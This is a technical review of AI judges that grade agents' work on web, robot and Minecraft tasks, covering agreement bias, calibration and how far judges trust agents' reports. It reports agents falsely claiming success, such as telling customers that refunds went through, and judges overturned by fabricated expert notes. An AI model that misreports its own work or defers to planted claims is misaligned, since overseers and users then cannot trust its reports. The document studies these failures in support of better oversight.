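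This is strong evidence that agreement bias is not a fixed property of model judges, at least on the web. It is less clear how much of the method would transfer to robots. Choosing the right screenshots works because a web page usually displays what happened, whereas a robot's camera may never show that a peg stopped a millimetre short.

### A judge that interrupts a robot

Andrade and colleagues also tried their method on a simulated robot arm, which had to insert an L-shaped hook into a base and hang a wrench on it. The judge checked the scene every 20 time steps, in attempts of up to 700 steps, and could make the robot's control program discard its planned movements and generate new ones. In the two-step version, the model first predicted from the opening image what the scene should look like by that point, then compared the prediction with the current image.

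| Condition | Finished at least one part | Finished both parts | Replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 68% | 24% | 88 |
| Ordinary judge | 78% | 16% | 89 |
| Two-step judge | 72% | 32% | 96 |

The ordinary judge seems to have made the robot worse at the complete task, while the two-step judge made it better. Andrade and colleagues attribute the first result to agreement bias. They say the judge helped the robot through the first part of the task but then approved too much to help it finish the second.

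The evidence for this is weak. Each condition had 50 attempts, so the percentages for finishing both parts represent 12, 8 and 16 successes. Chance could easily produce the difference between 12 and 16, and even the difference between 8 and 16 is borderline. Leniency doesn't explain why a judge would be worse than no judge, since a judge that approved everything would not interfere with the robot. The ordinary judge triggered about as many replans as happened without it, so bad timing is at least as plausible an explanation. The experiment measured how well the robot did but not how often the judge was right, which would have settled the question.

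### Eagerness to please

Models' failure to use what they know doesn't explain why they approve by default. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback is part of the cause. People reward answers they like, so models may learn to confuse pleasing answers with true ones. Earlier research has found that such training can make chatbots flatter their users.

This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. A test would compare the same model before and after that stage of its training. The analogy with flattery is also imperfect, because the judge isn't talking to the agent and sees only its actions, not its explanations. The bias appeared even though the prompt included an instruction not to assume that the work was correct or incorrect.

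In robotics, a competing explanation is that models have been trained on too few failures. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, point out that public robot recordings mostly show successes, because researchers publish them to train other robots. They trained one judge only on successful attempts and another on successes and failures from the same starting positions. The successes-only judge was 26% less accurate at telling successes from failures.

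Lee and colleagues similarly found that their judge's average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points when they left their artificially created failures out of the training data. Both experiments show that a robot judge needs to learn from failures, but not that a lack of failures in training explains why general-purpose models are lenient, particularly on shopping websites, where the agent is not a robot.

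### A judge weaker than the agent

A judge might also miss mistakes because the agent is more capable than the judge. Andrade and colleagues tested this on the web tasks by pairing two judges with agents built on three different models.

| Judge | Agent | Agent's true success rate | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
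| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The ability gap between judge and agent clearly matters. The weaker judge passed 72% of the stronger agent's failures, and both judges were more lenient towards the stronger agent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 37% of the failures by agents weaker than itself, so a more capable judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A judge's bias towards agents like itself isn't the main cause, because GPT-4.1 passed 48% of the Gemini agent's failures on the same tasks.

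Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern. A strong agent completes the easy tasks, so its failures are mostly on hard tasks, which would be difficult to judge whichever agent attempted them.

A judge that is more lenient with more capable agents exaggerates the gap between agents. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by 20 points and the Gemini 2.5 agent's by 26, so its verdicts would have put the gap between them at 22 points when it was really 16.

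### Failures that a judge can't see

Leniency doesn't explain every false positive. Sudhakar and colleagues showed models two frames from attempts at the same robot task and asked which showed more progress. General leniency shouldn't affect the answer, because a model that overrates both frames still has to choose between them. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, such as moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On recordings from another eight tasks, it was right 55.4% of the time.

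Small differences are hard to judge. For example, a gripper that is a millimetre out of line looks very much like one that is about to succeed. Two earlier methods for judging progress were right 73% of the time on average when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but 56% of the time when they were one to five seconds apart.

A few of these comparisons may be impossible, because a successful attempt and a failed one from the same starting position look almost identical at first. But the judge that Sudhakar and colleagues trained on both kinds of attempt was right 93.6% of the time on the kitchen tasks, so most of the frames contained enough evidence. Its accuracy fell to 74% on tasks it hadn't trained on.

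### How often robot judges are wrong now

Agreement bias is harder to establish for robots than for web agents. GPT-5 leaned towards approval on the web and desktop tasks but towards rejection in Wu and Gao's test on robot clips. The tasks, prompts and evidence all differed, so a developer can't assume that a model lenient in one setting will be lenient in another.

The largest robot comparisons don't show whether models score too generously or too harshly. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot and measured how far each model's scores were from the correct ones on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85 and the newer GPT-5.2 by 0.89. These averages don't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. If the task is to open a drawer, a 5 for a drawer left closed counts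 as the same size of error as a 1 for a drawer that was opened.

RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained themselves, came first with an average error of 0.67. But most of the failures in its training data and in the benchmark were artificial. Lee and colleagues made them by cutting short a video of a successful attempt or pairing it with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. GPT-5 mini checked the labels, and the person who verified each label could see GPT-5 mini's explanation, which may have helped the model come second.

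RoboReward 8B did much worse when Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on their own collection of 2,197 attempts, where three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, did best with 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. The team could compare five specialised judges with the general-purpose models underlying them, and all five judges did worse. One likely reason is that artificial failures leave traces, such as a video that stops abruptly, and a judge can learn to recognise these instead of the failure. This can't be the whole explanation, because RoboReward 8B also beat the general-purpose models on the part of its own benchmark with natural failures, though it had trained on other attempts from the same source.

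Navasardyan and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models systematically leaned towards reporting success when the evidence was ambiguous. More reasoning effort didn't fix this. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones, but hard cases probably produce both long reasoning and errors, so the extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors. Two of the specialised judges, however, answered "failure" to almost everything.

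More recent judges have done better in narrower tests. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol seldom gave high final scores to failed attempts. The specialised judge in *RoboJev* reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by a type of robot it had trained on. Since the TPR can't exceed 1, its TNR was at least 0.904, so it passed fewer than one failure in ten. Its AUROC on that robot was 0.993, compared with 0.890 on unfamiliar robots and laboratories.

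## How much should the judge believe what it is told?

Some of the evidence a judge receives consists of claims. For example, the chat that Mohan Doss and colleagues give the MineNPC-Task judge may include messages from the agent it is judging. An inventory list comes from the game itself, but a chat message shows only that a person or program wrote it. The message's value as evidence of success depends on how likely the writer was to write the same thing after a failure.

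### The weight of "done"

The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the agent writes "done" after a success than after a failure:

LR = P("done" | success) / P("done" | failure)

To use it, the judge takes the odds of success suggested by the rest of the evidence and multiplies them by this ratio:

odds after the message = odds before the message × LR

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, so the odds of success start at 1 to 1. If it writes "done" after 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures, the message is three times as likely after a success as after a failure. The odds become 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance of success. If it writes "done" after every attempt, the odds stay at 1 to 1, however confident or detailed the message is.

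Some real agents report success regardless of the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined four designs for agents that carry out tasks in simulated shopping, payment and email apps. Two of the four recorded "success" whenever they finished.

The Minecraft judges treat a worker's message of success in opposite ways. S-Agents accepts it as proof, which amounts to setting the ratio to infinity, while Odyssey ignores it, which amounts to setting the ratio to 1.

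The multiplication also assumes that the message adds something new. If the agent based its report on camera frames the judge has already studied, the judge should use a ratio measured on attempts with similar frames, so that it doesn't count the same frames twice.

### How often agents' reports are true

*Done, But Not Sure*, by Chen and colleagues, presents VIGIL, a benchmark of simulated household tasks that measures how reliable such reports are for embodied agents. Its 1,000 episodes are split equally among eight kinds of task. In the simpler ones, the agent must click on a visible object, walk up to one, find one that is out of view, or report whether one is open or switched on. In the harder ones, it must open, switch on or move things, sometimes after a search or with an obstacle in the way. The main comparison covers 20 models.

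At each step the agent gets one first-person image and can move, look up or down, act on an object by choosing a pixel, or file a report. It has no map and gets no signal that an action worked, and its only memory is a text record of up to 20 turns. The episode ends when the agent files a report, runs out of steps or makes too many invalid moves. The report has a short justification and a status, such as "success", "fail" or "open", which a script checks against the simulator's hidden state.

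Each episode receives two scores:

- W = 1 if the goal has been reached in the world, and 0 otherwise
- B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ended the episode with a correct report, and 0 otherwise

An agent that switches on the right lamp and then wanders until its steps run out has W = 1 and B = 0. This is common for some models. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but their average B was 37.1% and 17.4%. In half of the episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never filed a report.

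The opposite mistake is a false report, whose status doesn't match the hidden state.

| Model | B | False reports | B as a share of B plus false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.1% | 69.9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.7% | 54.0% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4% | 24.6% | 70% |

The last column is roughly the share of reports that were right. The calculation requires both rates to be shares of the same total, which they are. Claude Sonnet 4 made 650 false claims of success, which is more than 69.9% of its 923 reports or of its 748 failures, so the 69.9% must be a share of all 1,000 episodes.

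The column leaves out honest reports of failure, which count towards neither rate. Gemini made these in 0.6% of episodes and Claude in 1.3%, so leaving them out hardly affects those models' figures. GPT-5.4 made them in about 11% of episodes, and counting them as right would raise its share from 31% to 40%.

Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came at zero task progress, meaning that the agent had not moved closer to the target, changed its state or met any other part of the goal. The model may have misread the scene, or it may use "success" as a standard way to end an episode, and the benchmark provides no way to tell which. The prompt told agents not to claim success just because a scene looked plausible, but this advice seems to have had little effect. Removing it changed average B by at most 4.8 points in any of 20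 openly released model configurations.

A judge with a state diff could catch many of these claims. If the task was to open a fridge and the diff shows that no door has moved, the judge can disregard the agent's report.

### From reports to likelihood ratios

Gemini's reports are right more often than Claude's partly because Gemini completes more tasks. The likelihood ratio separates the value of a report from the agent's skill. The table below gives this ratio, calculated from the paper's counts for the 875 episodes with a goal to achieve, excluding those where the task is only to report an object's state. The calculation assumes that all the false claims of success came from these 875 episodes.

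| Model | Reported "success" after a success | Reported "success" after a failure | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success before and after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 154 of 160 | 650 of 715 | 1.1 | 18% → 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 451 of 458 | 225 of 417 | 1.8 | 52% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 157 of 176 | 302 of 699 | 2.1 | 20% → 34% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 105 of 291 | 49 of 584 | 4.3 | 33% → 68% |

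A report of success from Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, is almost worthless as evidence. Of the three models in the previous table, Gemini is the most likely to be right when it reports success, but its reports are slightly weaker evidence than GPT-5.4's. The judge should be fairly optimistic when Gemini reports success, mainly because Gemini was fairly likely to succeed anyway.

GPT-5.4's ratio may be too favorable. The model made about 190 other false reports after failing these tasks, and the scoring rules imply that they used labels such as "open" or "on". Some of these reports were probably claims of success in different words.

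The judge should trust InternVL's reports most because InternVL seldom reports success after a failure. A missing report from InternVL is less informative. It filed no report in 717 of the 1,000 episodes, but had reached the goal in 201 of them. Gemini had reached the goal in only 4 of the 184 episodes where it filed no report. The judge should therefore treat a missing report as strong evidence of failure from Gemini but only weak evidence from InternVL.

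None of these ratios is high enough to justify accepting a report without other evidence. They also apply only to these models, tasks and prompts, so a developer would have to measure the ratio again for a Minecraft agent.

### Does better feedback make the reports more accurate?

An agent might make false reports because it doesn't realise that its actions are failing. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the ten models two extra signals after each action, showing whether the object was too far away and whether something had blocked the agent's path. Real robots often have similar information from their joints and motors. The signals did not show whether the task was complete.

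| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Change in false reports | Change in episodes that ran out of steps without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |

The changes are in percentage points. Gemini correctly reported nearly all of the additional tasks it completed. Claude made far fewer false reports, but mostly because it kept going longer, and its B barely rose. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in about half of all episodes. Better information about individual actions therefore helps some agents complete more tasks, but it doesn't reliably help them recognise when they have finished.

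VIGIL tests agents reporting on their own work, not separate judges. A model that makes false reports as an agent might still judge another agent's attempt well, especially if it sees snapshots from before and after the attempt. But a judge that relies on the agent's report may repeat the agent's mistakes, even ones it could have avoided by looking for itself.

### Judges that repeat the agent's claims

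There is good evidence that judges of software agents give such claims too much weight. Advani studied customer-service agents in simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. In 45% of airline failures and 48% of retail failures, the agent ended by falsely claiming to have completed the task, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. In telecom, the figure was 3%. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may discourage false claims, but other explanations are hard to rule out with only one such set of tasks.

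Five judge models then read full conversations and tried to tell these false claims from real successes. The best AUROC with any prompt was 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. Three of the judges rated conversations with a confident ending as more complete than those with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had really happened.

Hiding the agent's final message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, which suggests that the message was not the judges' only problem. A simple text classifier trained on labelled conversations reached about 0.83 on new tasks, so the conversations contained useful clues. The classifier had learned how well particular wording predicted success in this setting, which the judges had to guess. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell below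 0.70.

An agent's private reasoning can mislead a judge just as its public messages can. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. In another case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim as fact.

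### A false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges still rely on claims when they can check the facts themselves. To investigate an agent's work, the four judges could query a database, inspect files, run code or search the web, depending on the task. The tasks came from five datasets covering databases, file systems, web research, terminal work and fixing software bugs. None of them involved an embodied agent.

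Each judge assessed each attempt three times without a note, and the majority verdict became the baseline. The judge then assessed the attempt three more times with a note in its instructions that contradicted the baseline. The note claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and was confident that it had met all the requirements, or that it had left some unmet. No expert had reviewed the attempt, and the note's verdict was wrong whenever the baseline was correct.

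The note overturned an average of 40% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts across the five datasets, the highest rate of the four judges, and 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. For individual judges and datasets, the rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks (36 of 47 correct verdicts). Without a note, Opus was the most accurate judge, at 76.3%. With the note added only where it was false, Opus's accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four.

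Brown and colleagues had three other model instances compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original investigation and sort the errors into three types.

A judge over-trusts a note when it investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then gives the note's verdict instead. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct but still failed the attempt, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

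In a **hallucination**, the judge invents evidence or a requirement that supports the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, then decided that the agent had been working in a backup folder and that the real one was somewhere else, although there was no other folder to sort.

A judge given a note claiming success under-investigates when it stops checking at the first sign that the note is right. In one case, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge checked the original tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note claiming success, it never looked at the original tables and gave the work 95.

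Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' errors, while the smaller judges' errors were spread more evenly across the three types. These shares are approximate because models sorted the errors by interpreting other models' behaviour, and one of the sorters was Opus 4.7 itself. But they suggest that more tools would not have helped the Claude judges much, since they usually had the evidence they needed.

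A judge should give some weight to a reliable expert's opinion, and sometimes that will justify changing its verdict. The judge in the customer-record case had no direct way of knowing that its expert didn't exist, but it still gave the expert's note too much weight. Without the note, its confidence in success was 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If an expert is nine times as likely to report failure after a failure as after a success, the note should lower the odds to 11 to 1, which is still a 92% chance of success. This likelihood ratio would have to be more than 99 to justify changing the verdict, assuming the judge's original confidence was accurate.

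### Why allegations of failure have more effect

Notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success on four of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Correct approvals overturned by a note alleging failure | Correct rejections overturned by a note alleging success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File systems | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal work | 28% | 5% |
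| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

This result is compatible with agreement bias, the tendency of judges to approve flawed work, because a judge can be lenient by default and still give in quickly to an accusation. Agreement bias concerns the verdicts a judge gives without outside pressure, whereas Brown and colleagues measured how easily a note changes verdicts that were already correct.

Leniency could even help cause the difference. If a judge approves work unless it finds a serious problem, its correct rejections will mostly involve obvious failures, which are hard to excuse. Its correct approvals will include many attempts that it checked only lightly, so a note can easily raise doubts about them. A judge can also find fault with almost any work. In one web research task, the judge accepted a link when it had no note, but with the note it complained that the same link led to the simplified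 version of Wikipedia instead of the main one.

Brown and colleagues suggest that software bugs may be an exception because a passing test is hard to dispute. They also suggest that the judges may have seen some of these well-known tasks in training.

It is unclear how large these effects would be for embodied agents. A judge looking at a blurry picture of a wall has much less decisive evidence than one that can count rows in a database, so it might be more easily swayed by what it is told. A researcher could test this in Minecraft by adding a false message to the chat records of attempts whose outcomes are known.

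Chat messages may have less influence than the notes did, because they don't usually come from an expert or appear in the judge's instructions. In a related experiment, Sonnet 4.6 went through a list of possible errors in failed attempts. When its instructions included a claim that an expert had found every error on the list, it added 77% of the errors it had previously left out. It added 43% when the same claim was in a message at the end of the agent's own record. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average in the main task.

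### What to do with the chat

The simplest policy is to leave chat out of the judge's evidence, as Wang and colleagues did in Voyager. The agent then can't pass by merely claiming success, but the judge also misses messages that explain a failure, such as one reporting that the agent has no hoe. It misses the player's messages too, and "thanks, got them" from a player is much better evidence of a delivery than "here you go" from the agent. When a task asks the agent to find something out, the judge has to see the agent's answer in order to judge it.

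Another option is Odyssey's rule, which lets chat count only as evidence against success. It would catch few failures by agents like those in VIGIL, because they rarely admit to failing. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 423 times and honestly reported failure only 6 times. The rule also leaves the judge exposed to allegations of failure, which did the most damage on four of the five datasets. Messages can also go out of date, for example if an agent reports a missing hoe and then makes one.

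The strictest policy is to require physical evidence for every claim. If the agent writes that it has built a wall, the judge must find the wall in a camera frame or a list of block positions. The judge prompt in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, partly follows this policy. An agent's statement that it has found the cheapest item doesn't satisfy the criterion by itself. But the prompt also accepts a final summary as evidence if it explicitly reports the outcome, so the agent's own account can still count as evidence for much of its work. A basic prompt in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) is less strict, and tells the judge to use the agent's reasoning along with the screenshots and actions.

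A written instruction to cite evidence may not be enough to keep a judge from deferring to a note. When Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to cite a specific observation for each requirement, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. The judge could cite sound evidence and still interpret it to suit the note. A one-line warning not to defer to anyone else's verdict reduced the share to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Across all four judges, about a third of such corrections came from better investigation.

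A designer can keep some of that benefit by turning claims into questions. In the experiment with the list of errors, when the judge was told that an expert had found the errors it had left out, it added 46% to 65% of them, depending on the wording. When it was asked to check for them, it added only 22% to 24%. Before the judge sees the chat, software could replace "I finished the wall" with a request to check whether the wall is finished. The judge would then still know to look for the wall, without being told that it is finished.

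## What does a confidence score tell you?

A judge can report a confidence score along with its verdict. The MineNPC-Task judge gives a number from 0 to 10, and other judges give a probability that the attempt succeeded. Designers use these scores to decide which verdicts to act on, so they need to know what a 7 or a 0.7 means.

### Two doubts in one number

A single confidence score combines two reasons a judge should be unsure: the evidence may not settle whether the task succeeded, and the judge may have misread the evidence.

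In the cobblestone example, 70 deliveries and 30 failures left the same evidence, so even a perfect judge should give success a probability of 0.7. Now suppose the task is to build a wall of eight blocks. A clear picture shows every block, but the judge's count leads to the wrong verdict 30% of the time. If it approves the wall, it should again report about 0.7. A more capable model would count the blocks correctly, but it still couldn't find out where the cobblestones went. Asking the player would show whether the cobblestones were delivered, but it would waste the player's time in the wall example because the picture already shows every block.

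One way to separate doubt caused by the evidence from doubt caused by the judge is to show the same evidence to a careful person. If the person can't tell whether the task succeeded either, the evidence is probably inadequate, as with the 65 of 200 community clips that the human labeller for *RoboJev* couldn't settle. Another way is to give the same judge different evidence. RoboJev ranked attempts in unfamiliar settings much less accurately when given only the final frame, so much of its uncertainty with one frame should come from the evidence.

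A judge could also report two numbers, the chance that the evidence shows the outcome and the chance that, if it does, the judge's verdict is right. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) looks for the first number in the internal activity of video models, as a signal that a model has seen enough to answer. RoboJev and most other judges report only one number.

### Written scores and token probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and then software picks one. A written score doesn't show these probabilities. If a designer asks for a score out of 10, the model may write "8" when that token had a probability of 0.95, or when it had a probability of 0.40 and "7" was almost as likely.

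The alternative is to read the probabilities directly, as RoboJev's software does with the model's raw scores for the tokens "true" and "false", z₁ and z₀:

p = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + exp(z₁/T))

T is a constant called the temperature, which the developer sets using labelled attempts. RoboJev sets T to 0.9 and also adds two tiny corrections to the raw scores. If z₁ exceeds z₀ by 2, p is 0.88 when T is 1 and 0.90 when T is 0.9. Lowering T moves all probabilities except 0.5 further from 0.5, without changing their order.

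p measures how strongly the model favours the word "true", which need not match the chance that the robot succeeded. These probabilities can also cluster near 1. In *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026), which tested vision-language models on views from several cameras, about 65% of the probabilities from one type of query were above 0.9999. To keep only the most confident half of those answers, a designer would have to set a cutoff with at least five decimal places.

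Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine the two approaches. They ask for a score on a scale, but instead of taking the token the model would write, they average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ p(v) × v

Suppose a model rates one attempt 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, and another attempt 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. It would write "5" for both, but the weighted scores are 4.9 and 4.6.

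Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the same two attempts at speeding up a database query 100 times. One of the attempts had failed. With written scores from 1 to 5, the attempts tied 88 times and the better one won 12 times. With weighted scores, the better one won 69 times and lost 31 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have given it about 56 wins, so the hidden probabilities did contain some information, but less than the jump from 12 to 69 suggests. A 20-level scale raised the wins to 77. A finer scale rounds off less of the information the model already had but, as Kwok and colleagues point out, gives it no new information about the attempt.

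The method also worked on robot videos. On 500 pairs, one version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 picked the video with more progress 70.8% of the time with written scores and 87.4% with weighted ones. The test with weighted scores also used eight repeated evaluations, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain. Kwok and colleagues also report that their method cut the average error of the robot judge RoboReward 8B from 1.11 to 0.72 points, but this result is less convincing. Lee and colleagues, who built that judge, measured an average error of 0.67 without the method, so the starting point of 1.11 may be unusually poor.

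This method requires access to the token probabilities, which some leading models don't expose. Kwok and colleagues suggest passing such a model's written reasoning to an open model and reading the open model's probabilities instead.

They describe finer scores as better calibrated, but most of their tests measure whether the better attempt gets the higher score. *TOPReward* (2026) has a similar limit. It builds a success score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and reports an AUROC of 0.965 on 279 robot attempts. A judge that gave every success 0.02 and every failure 0.01 would get a perfect AUROC, though nobody should take its 0.02 as a 2% chance of success.

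### Calibration, with ten verdicts

A judge is calibrated if its numbers match what happens, so that 80% of the attempts it scores at 0.8 succeed. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the scores into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average score in each bin with the success rate there. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

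ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in b − success rate in b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in bin b and N is the total. Some papers instead compare confidence in the verdict with how often the verdict is right, so a 0.1 chance of success becomes 0.9 confidence in "failure".

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared distance between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

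Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Suppose a judge scores ten attempts, of which five succeed.

| Probability of success from the judge | Attempts | Real successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the four successes at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the failure at 0.9 contributes 0.81. The success at 0.3 contributes 0.49 and the four failures at 0.3 contribute 0.09 each. The total is 1.70, and dividing by the ten cases gives a Brier score of 0.17. Lower is better for both measures.

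Ten attempts are far too few to measure calibration. The success rate among five attempts can only be a multiple of 0.2, so a score of 0.9 always differs from it by at least 0.1. Even a perfectly calibrated judge that gave these scores would have an ECE of at least 0.10.

A worse problem with the ECE, which more data wouldn't fix, is that a program can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing successes from failures. Half of the attempts here succeeded, so a program that gave every attempt 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.25, worse than the judge's 0.17, and its AUROC would be 0.5, compared with the judge's 0.8.

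Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in their experiments for *VLAConf*. While a robot is working, their system estimates the probability that it will succeed. The system uses the internal state of the robot's control program, so it measures something closer to the agent's own confidence than to a judge's. On simulated tasks, a constant guess based on past success rates had the lowest ECE of four methods (0.017) but an AUROC of exactly 0.5. VLAConf had a higher ECE (0.062), but a better Brier score (0.068 against 0.094) and an AUROC of 0.876.

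VLAConf does less well in the same comparison on a real robot. Huang and colleagues report its Brier scores for 151 attempts at three tasks. The last column below shows the Brier score of a constant guess equal to each task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
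| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant guess has a better Brier score on all three, though only someone who knew the success rates in advance could make it. VLAConf may still have ranked the attempts usefully, but Huang and colleagues don't report AUROC alongside these figures. They conclude that the signal remains informative on real robots, but these Brier scores only weakly support that.

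### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

RoboJev shows more clearly how a judge's calibration changes between settings, because one released model was given the same kind of test twice. One test used the SO-101, a small robot arm that also appears in the model's training data. The other used attempts from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera set-up that were left out of the model's robot training.

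| Test | Attempts | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar robot | 268 | 95.2% | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Unfamiliar settings | 459 | 78.2% | 0.148 | 0.162 |

In the unfamiliar settings, attempts tended to succeed more often than RoboJev's probabilities indicated, which is the opposite of agreement bias. A developer who accepted only attempts scored above 0.8 would therefore reject more good attempts than expected.

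Training on robots seems to have improved RoboJev's accuracy on the familiar robot, the SO-101, but not in unfamiliar settings. The model it started from, given the same frames, had a balanced accuracy of 88.1% on the SO-101 and 79.4% in the unfamiliar settings. RoboJev scored seven points higher on the SO-101 and about one point lower in the unfamiliar settings.

*RoboJev* also compares the judge with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its probability as part of its answer, while RoboJev's was read from its tokens. Astra's balanced accuracy was 93.3% on the familiar robot and 77.8% in the unfamiliar settings. RoboJev's lead of 1.9 points on the familiar robot could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 5.2. Astra received only four frames from the main camera, while RoboJev received ten, plus the final frames from any side cameras. On two SO-101 tasks that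 RoboJev hadn't trained on, Astra did better even with fewer frames, scoring 96.3% to RoboJev's 92.5% on 80 attempts.

The two judges aren't independent, either. About a fifth of RoboJev's training records have labels based on answers from Astra and other large models, so RoboJev may have learned some of Astra's mistakes. Astra's AUROC of 0.987 on the familiar robot shows that a written probability can rank attempts well. The comparison doesn't show whether written probabilities are worse than token probabilities, because the models, training and frames all differ.

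On community videos, RoboJev labelled 126 of 135 attempts correctly, one more than Astra, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.027. The ECE leaves out the 65 ambiguous clips. A good judge should give most of those clips a middling score, but a judge that gave them 0.99 would get the same ECE.

### Asking a Minecraft agent how sure it is

*Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of the request affects written confidence. The researchers gave agents built on three models 30 Minecraft tasks, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. As it worked, each agent stated its confidence in what it saw and what it planned to do. The researchers averaged these numbers over the steps of each task and compared the averages with the results.

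When Yu and colleagues simply asked for a confidence level, the agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V had an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. Asking again in a separate session, where the model reviewed its own answer, improved these to 0.21 and 0.76. They were 0.16 and 0.83 when the model first reasoned step by step, and 0.15 and 0.82 when it first wrote a plan. The two models specialised for Minecraft also improved but stayed much worse, with ECEs of at least 0.26. Yu and colleagues suggest that the specialised training had damaged these models' general language ability, including how well they could express doubt.

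These numbers measure the agent's confidence that its next steps will work, not a judge's confidence that a finished attempt succeeded. An agent can be well calibrated about whether it will find a diamond and still fail to notice afterwards that it picked up the wrong stone. A developer of judges could try the same prompts, but would have to measure again whether they help.

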